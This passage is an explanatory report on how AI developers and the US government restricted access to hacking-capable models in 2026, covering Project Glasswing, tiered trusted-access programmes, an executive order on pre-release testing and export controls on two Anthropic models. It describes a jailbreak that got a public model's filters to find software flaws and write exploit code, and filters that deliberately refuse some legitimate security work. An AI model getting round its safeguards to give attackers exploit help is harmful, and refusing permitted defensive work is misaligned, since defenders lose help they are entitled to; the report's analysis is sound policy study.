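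In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, checking flaws, reporting them to the software's makers and distributing repairs took longer than finding them. Three security organisations warned in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Zhipu released its open-weight GLM-5.3 just over three months later.

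Opinion on the restriction quickly divided. The software developer Simon Willison thought it necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, 2026). Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought the model "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate it. The complaint was partly justified in the first days, when nearly all the public evidence came from Anthropic, which stood to gain from the attention. AISI's results soon answered part of the complaint.

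### How large the jump was

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic's announcement had praised together. An attacker must find a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a program, and then work out how to exploit it, which means using the weakness to do something the program's owner never intended.

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April, was about three months ahead.

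Some critics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch AI traced the disagreement partly to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Several early comparisons used a preliminary version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Many of the benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models, so both scored near the maximum.

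The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 organisations Epoch AI tracked, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the partners had also started using Anthropic's credits to spend far more on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, said even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had shown, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in an entire program.

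The partners' accounts varied. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, received reports of one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantage here was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. That still saves defenders time, since a person must check each report.

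The review supports Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from attackers, because the model was furthest ahead in exploitation. It gives less support to the idea that defenders needed the model to protect themselves. With enough funding, searches using ordinary models might have found many of the same flaws. Results from Claude Security, which Anthropic built on its publicly available Opus 4.8, also suggest this. CyberScoop reports that customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

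### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI chose to admit more people and to vary what each of them could do. It had started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber early in 2026. A week after Anthropic's announcement, it added levels to the programme and offered the most trusted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In May it moved the programme to its newer model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels:

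| Level | Who gets it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Any customer | Ordinary programming and security work, such as reviewing code and installing fixes |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted defenders | Studying malicious software, judging which flaws are urgent, and building a demonstration attack to check that a repair works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, after stronger checks | Authorised attacks on live systems to test their defences |

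Suppose a security engineer asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw. The ordinary model refuses and offers a tool that checks whether a system is vulnerable. With trusted access, the model writes the demonstration for use on a test machine but will not run it against a live website. OpenAI also blocks requests at this level to steal passwords, hide inside a network or break into other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run the demonstration against a live website if the engineer has permission to test the site.

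The top model is barely more capable than the others, because OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less. The levels therefore limit how much of the same ability a customer can use, whereas under Glasswing an organisation either had access to the model or did not.

Applicants describe their organisation, its security experience and the work they want to do, and may have to prove their identity. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen security more widely. Approval is not automatic, and a customer cannot get top-level access by paying for it. Individuals who use the most permissive models must protect their accounts with a phishing-resistant login, because a criminal who stole such an account would gain its privileges. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not share their access with their customers.

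The vetting can establish who someone is more easily than what they will do. A licensed security tester with a grudge would pass, and OpenAI cannot always tell from a request whether a system's owner has agreed to a test, so monitoring is also needed to catch misuse by vetted users.

The two companies' approaches have since converged. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and offered Mythos 5 to the existing users of Mythos Preview. In September Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI planned to limit the advanced hacking features of GPT-6 Astra. The following month Anthropic divided its own programme into three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. The lowest tier covers defensive work and is open to individuals who show a passport or similar document. The middle tier allows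 authorised attacks and takes up to 75 people from each approved organisation. The highest tier, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, takes up to 25, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

### Bans by country and ownership

The companies also exclude customers because of where they are or who owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API requests from unsupported countries. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic may ban accounts that try to connect from unsupported countries.

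A Chinese company can get around a rule based on location by using a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore barred any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions from using Claude, regardless of where it operated. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help China's army or to train competing models. One of its executives told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

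The ban resembles an export control, but it is part of a private contract. Anthropic could impose it without a licence, a public notice or a finding about any particular customer, and a company that loses its account has no agency to appeal to. Anthropic can enforce the ban only if customers tell the truth or it notices when they don't. Five months later it reported fraudulent accounts, which suggests that determined companies could still get access.

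People whom the companies don't suspect of wrongdoing can also lose access. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* mentions a report that the American bank Goldman Sachs had blocked Claude for its staff in Hong Kong, which is not on Anthropic's list.

### Problems with leaving access to the companies

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced hacking tools to defend themselves. In June, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, from mythos.one, reports that in September a successor, Mythos 5.1, was available only to organisations in the United States.

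Choosing a few large software makers first is defensible because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who will never use the model. But a hospital that runs specialised or old software gets little from this. Small organisations also tend to hire outside firms for their security, and OpenAI's rules prevent those firms from extending their trusted access to clients. Anthropic permits some work for clients but requires separate approval for each service. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

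Even defenders with access to a model may have their requests refused. A request to demonstrate a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from someone trying to fix the flaw or someone trying to exploit it, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers also blocks some defenders. Anthropic called such mistakes "inevitable" when it introduced its biology classifiers. When it released Fable 5, its head of research products told Axios that the company was being deliberately cautious and would divert some legitimate security work to a weaker model.

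Vetting reduces these mistakes for people who have time to apply. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days and for its middle tier within two weeks, though it says high demand is slowing the middle tier. A company that finds an intruder in its network cannot wait that long. If it has not already applied, it may have to use an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, as the intruder probably already does.

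The companies that make these decisions also profit from them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The launch partners included two large security vendors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors had to wait. They also included Google and Amazon, which have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. There were good reasons to include all of them, since so many people rely on their software. But Anthropic did not have to publish its criteria or justify a refusal, so an excluded competitor could not tell whether it had been refused for security or business reasons. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work.

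In April no public agency was ready to do the job. The companies knew their models better than the government did, and they could at least act immediately on their test results. But officials know more about which foreign groups are planning attacks, and they answer to voters. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, argued that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that matter to national security.

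By the start of May, the White House had already asked Anthropic not to give Mythos Preview to more organisations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Transformer. Officials feared that the model would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The White House had no specific legal power to stop the expansion and had set no standard for when a model was too dangerous to share. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but doing so risked worsening its already bad relationship with the government.

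## June 2026: the US order on government access before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up a voluntary process through which companies could let the government examine the AI models most capable of hacking before giving them to selected outside organisations. Trump had spent his first year back in office removing rules on AI, and less than two weeks before signing the order he had refused to sign an almost identical text. The order formalised what the White House had been doing by request that spring, when it asked Anthropic not to share Mythos Preview more widely.

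### Deregulation with some testing

Trump issued Executive Order 14179, the first AI order of his second term, three days after he revoked Biden's. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that national security had for too long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also gained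 the job of opposing foreign regulation of American technology.

The action plan followed in July. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces its argument that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy". The plan also told CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, on the grounds that foreign adversaries' models would probably soon match American ones. The plan therefore kept testing despite its push for deregulation, but as a way to gather intelligence, with no bearing on whether a company could release a model.

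In December, Trump issued an order, published in the Federal Register, that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the most onerous laws and make states with those laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The order directed Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. It did not create a federal safety test to replace the state laws.

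Two episodes involving Anthropic then made this position harder to maintain. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk" because it would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) lists that dispute and the April announcement of the company's Mythos Preview model among the reasons the administration changed its mind. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives about the model. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

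On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. Lutnick had limited CAISI to leading unclassified evaluations, but the new agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

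The government seemed unsure how much of this to publicize. NBC News' *Trump scraps signing of landmark executive order regulating AI* reports that the announcement disappeared from NIST's website several days after it went up.

### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

Officials were meanwhile drafting an order that would add a formal period of government access before release. The draft allowed up to 90 days, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

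Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out that a company taking part would release its model later than one that did not. They also doubt that CAISI had enough staff, since American companies had recently released six models within three months. That May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, so a 90-day delay could have used up most of an American company's lead over them. But 90 days was the maximum, and some of the wait would have overlapped with the company's own testing.

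Other objections concerned the order's design. A technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) asked why the Treasury should take a leading role in finding software flaws. The source also said that a company sharing a model with Washington might be unable to share it with allied governments that wanted to test it themselves.

The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. Trump had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI chief but still advised the president. Sacks reportedly relayed concerns that a voluntary review would become licensing in practice and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" (Insurance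 Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026).

The industry was divided over the draft, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI supported it. Trump's movement was also divided. Days before the ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged him to make testing mandatory.

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, with reviving the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had also told officials that their models were improving too quickly for the White House to put off an order forever. Trump approved a 30-day version after a meeting on 1 June, which Sacks joined by phone, and signed it privately the next day.

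According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks won the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary, and he and another official pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. However, the framework was already voluntary in the cancelled draft, and Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the same clause from a leaked copy. Sacks may have won those points earlier, but the delay gained the industry little beyond 60 days. BGR found only one other notable change, which added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the framework's drafters had to consult.

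### The text of section 3

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build the process with other offices.

The order first required a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", and a score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Read literally, the order leaves the choice of that score to the director of the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, after consultation with the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. Most commentators assume that the director also decides whether a particular model has reached it.

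A model qualifies under the order only on the basis of its hacking ability. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Keeping the criteria secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test, deliberately or not, and for foreign governments to learn what the NSA considers dangerous. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify. The public also gets no chance to comment on the criteria, as it usually would on a federal standard. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

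The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property
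- work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who receive the model early in order to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, no limit on their number, and no appeal process for rejected organisations. It gives the government a part in a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had been making themselves, but does not make that choice easier for outsiders to check. It also does not specify what should happen if officials find something alarming. They can warn the developer, but section 3 gives them no power to demand a repair or delay a release.

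The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model.

### When the 30 days end

The 30-day period in the order runs before release to other trusted partners, and the order sets no date for public release. Many accounts, including the Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) and WIRED's coverage, wrongly described the 30 days as a review before public release.

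Suppose a company gives the government access to a covered model on 1 September for the full 30 days. It can send the model to the chosen partners, perhaps a bank and a maker of operating systems, on 1 October. If those partners need two months to find and repair flaws in their own software, the public would get the model in December. The company could choose a shorter access period, since 30 days is a maximum, or decide never to sell the model widely.

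Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* corrects the error and warns that the government and a few companies could keep a model among themselves indefinitely, because the order sets no end to the partners' early access. That is possible, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview with no plan to release it to the public. But a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model usually wants to sell it to as many customers as it can, and the order leaves it free to do so.

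### Defenders first

Early access is useful only if the people who receive it can fix what they find, and most of section 2 deals with this. It gave the Pentagon and the committee that oversees national security systems 30 days to start strengthening their own networks. CISA had the same time to issue directives for civilian agencies and to help defenders obtain security tools, which could include covered frontier models. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the possible users. Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum on making the best models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

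Section 2 also required the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July, which companies could choose to join. If a bank, a cloud company and a federal agency all use AI to search the same open-source program for flaws, its few volunteer maintainers might receive three reports of one flaw, along with many false alarms. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the searching, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent, and coordinate the distribution of repairs.

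Sections 2 and 3 depend on each other because holding a model back from the public gives defenders time, and the clearinghouse is supposed to help them use it. Ferren and Nguyen describe the aim in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* as a window in which defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Ferren expects this to be difficult because finding flaws is often easier than fixing them. School districts and water plants already struggle to install ordinary updates, and the federal government had cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially.

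The choice of the Treasury puzzled many readers. The 2025 action plan had proposed a similar centre for sharing information about AI threats, to be led by the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. CSIS attributes the change to concern about banks and to Bessent's active role, while Ferren suggests the Treasury was one of the few departments with enough capacity left.

In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, Sara Ann Brackett notes that CISA and NIST were already duplicating some of each other's work on recorded flaws, and that the existing national database had a very large backlog. She thinks a third agency would probably add confusion unless it brings funding. The order provided none, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse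 in its next budget. The Service's analysts also warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws and confidential details about models would attract hackers.

Companies also had legal reasons to hesitate. Ropes & Gray points out that courts might later order disclosure of what a company had told the clearinghouse. A 2015 law protects some sharing of cybersecurity information, but a company would have to check that the law covered its reports.

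### Compared with Biden's order

Both presidents wanted officials to learn about dangerous models early, and neither order let the government block a release. They differ in almost everything else:

| | Executive Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for biological models | A high enough score on tests of hacking ability |
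| Subject | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of human control | Hacking |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Responsible agency | Commerce Department | NSA director for the threshold; Treasury, NSA and CISA for the framework |
| Secrecy | Published threshold | Classified tests and threshold |
| Legal force | Mandatory reports under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary, with no specific statute behind it |

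The trigger in Trump's order, a test of hacking ability, measures the danger more directly than a compute threshold does. It can identify a capable model that its developer trained with little compute, which a compute threshold would miss. Officials can also examine the model themselves instead of relying on tests the company chose to run.

The drawback is that testing cannot begin until there is a model to test. Before training begins, a company knows roughly how much computation it will use, so Biden's order could give officials months of warning. Trump's order calls for better evidence than Biden's did, but officials may hear nothing until the model is nearly finished, and companies do not have to provide any of it.

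### Early reactions

Supporters liked the order's flexibility. Kit Conklin, another contributor to the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, preferred it to a broad approval requirement because officials could study the riskiest models without slowing the industry in its race with China. DeBlanc-Knowles thought it would spare companies from inventing their own release procedures, as Anthropic had done with Project Glasswing. Nguyen argued that the government cannot assess abilities that only the developers can see, and that access would start to correct this. He also warned that too narrow a definition of covered models would let dangerous ones escape testing, while too broad a definition would give the few qualified testers too much to do.

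CSIS thought the order was too weak to make much practical difference. Five leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. It might even cause confusion, because hacking tests had been part of CAISI's job and companies now had two places to take their models. But CSIS gives too little weight to the selection of trusted partners, which the CAISI announcement did not mention. The NSA also knows far more than a standards agency about how states break into networks.

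Others saw the beginnings of a licensing system. Ropes & Gray expected that if most developers took part, those that refused would face informal pressure and reputational damage. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, said the industry still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory. Ferren predicted that the leading American companies would volunteer, if only to avoid stricter rules later, which suggests that they already felt pressure to take part.

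Large developers also had something to gain. Just Security argues that helping the government choose who gets the best models would strengthen their position against smaller competitors. On the day of the signing, OpenAI published its own proposals for governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would press for mandatory evaluations.

Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that the order could become a template for compulsory rules, but thought having no order would be worse. Without one, they argued, officials would keep making demands privately, case by case, and would probably write harsher rules in a panic after a serious AI-enabled attack. This argument depends on the order replacing private bargaining with a known procedure. The order did so only in part, because officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News'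 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system.

The clause against licensing offered developers less protection than it seemed to. It prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licence requirement, but it doesn't stop them from imposing one under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could already require export licences long before the order, and it used that power against two Anthropic models before the end of June.

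## June 2026: export controls on two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026, a week after the executive order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners. A user who got past all of Fable's filters would have had something close to Mythos.

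According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. US and British officials, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get around those safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report within three days of the launch.

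The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, as saying that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An administration official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That concern had some basis, since the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer cites an Associated Press report that a Mythos model had found flaws in classified US government systems.

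Anthropic replied that the flaws described in the Amazon report were minor and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they did not already have. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this view, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed it in an open letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The government did not publish its own evidence. Officials could still reasonably worry that a filter that failed on a harmless task might also fail on a dangerous one. That was a good reason to test the filters further, but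 a weaker reason to withdraw the model from everyone in the meantime.

### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date for the requirement. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented an Anthropic customer against the government.

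Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those users would do with the models.

The document was an is-informed letter, like those that stopped Nvidia's chip sales to China in 2022 and 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security can send such a letter privately, and the licence requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters also do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau could therefore impose the requirement with less consultation than it would normally need to approve a single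 licence.

Kessler declined to confirm a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He told the committee that the decision rested on a risk evaluation and that CAISI, the department's testing centre, carries out such evaluations. But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers rated the safeguards more highly than the order implied, although they may have reached that view only after 12 June.

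### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic could not reliably check people's nationality while they were using the models, so it turned the models off for everyone. Since permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons, a provider would need to know each user's immigration status as well as their citizenship. It would also need to know their location, because the letter covered exports to any destination. The examples below apply the letter literally and assume that using a model counts as receiving it.

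| User | Licence needed? | What Anthropic would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | Citizenship and location |
| French student in Ohio | Yes | Citizenship and immigration status |
| French citizen with US permanent residence, in Ohio | No | Immigration status, which a French passport does not show |
| US citizen visiting Paris | Yes | Location at the time of use |
| Canadian engineer at Anthropic's US offices | Yes | Its own personnel records |
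| US company's developers in Canada | Yes | Who is using the company's account, and where |

An internet address gives a rough location and a payment card may show a billing country, but neither establishes citizenship. Users of a company account are even harder to check, because hundreds of employees may share it, or the company may have built the model into a product for its own customers. Anthropic would have had to rely on those businesses to check people it had never dealt with. It also sold Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would have faced the same problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised both customers and developers to consider how they would establish users' nationality.

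Anthropic knew its employees' nationalities, but Rozenshtein pointed out that barring foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality data, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. This might let it comply with a future order without cutting off Americans. That would also make such an order easier to sustain, since American customers would have less reason to complain.

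### From partial exemption to withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). An annex listed these partners, and the exemption covered their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

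The restrictions on both models ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick wrote in a statement that day, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. Anthropic confirmed the date and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

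Anthropic gave more detail about its side of the settlement. It promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers available during testing. It also promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks, join the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It offered to help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard.

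Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. To leave a margin for error, Fable's filters already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, and Anthropic thought the Amazon technique had got only requests of this kind past them. The new filter makes Fable 5 less useful by interrupting ordinary programming and debugging more often, and it sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 could already do the work the new filter was meant to stop.

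Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on how to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone else find or obtain the technique?

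The opening question applies NTIA's marginal risk test to a jailbreak instead of a release. The Amazon finding would score low on it, which suits Anthropic. But with a shared scale, officials and the company could at least have argued about something more definite than whether the result was a "cyber weapon".

After the government formally withdrew the export controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a group of US organisations. It said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access, including for foreign partners, so officials kept a say over who received the model even though the legal requirement had ended.

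### The dispute with the Pentagon

Some people suspected that the export order was a punishment. Anthropic was already in court over the supply-chain designation it had received for refusing to drop its limits on how the Pentagon used Claude. After making the designation, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

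Judges have since disagreed about the Pentagon's motives and powers. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and could give no basis for expecting the company to sabotage its model. On 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in a separate case under a different statute. The majority held that the defence secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

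Neither ruling concerned the export order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the suspicion some support by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that allies of the administration denied any connection.

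Other facts suggest that the security concern was real. The warning came from Amazon, which loses money when Anthropic does badly. The Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days, while the Pentagon continued its dispute with Anthropic, and in the same month officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Security therefore explains the export order more convincingly than retaliation does, although bad relations may help explain why a disagreement over one report so quickly became a threat of prosecution.

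The Pentagon's dispute was about how the government may use AI. Officials had proposed contract terms that would let agencies use any AI tool they buy for all lawful government purposes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that these terms were still proposals at the end of June. On 5 June, Trump signed the memorandum on making the best models widely available to national security staff. The government was seeking freer use of frontier models in the same month that it cut off foreigners' access to two of them.

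### Two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One was Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (section 4817 in the U.S. Code), the 2018 mandate on emerging and foundational technologies. Subsection (b)(1) allows interim controls on these technologies, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence, which is almost exactly what an is-informed letter does.

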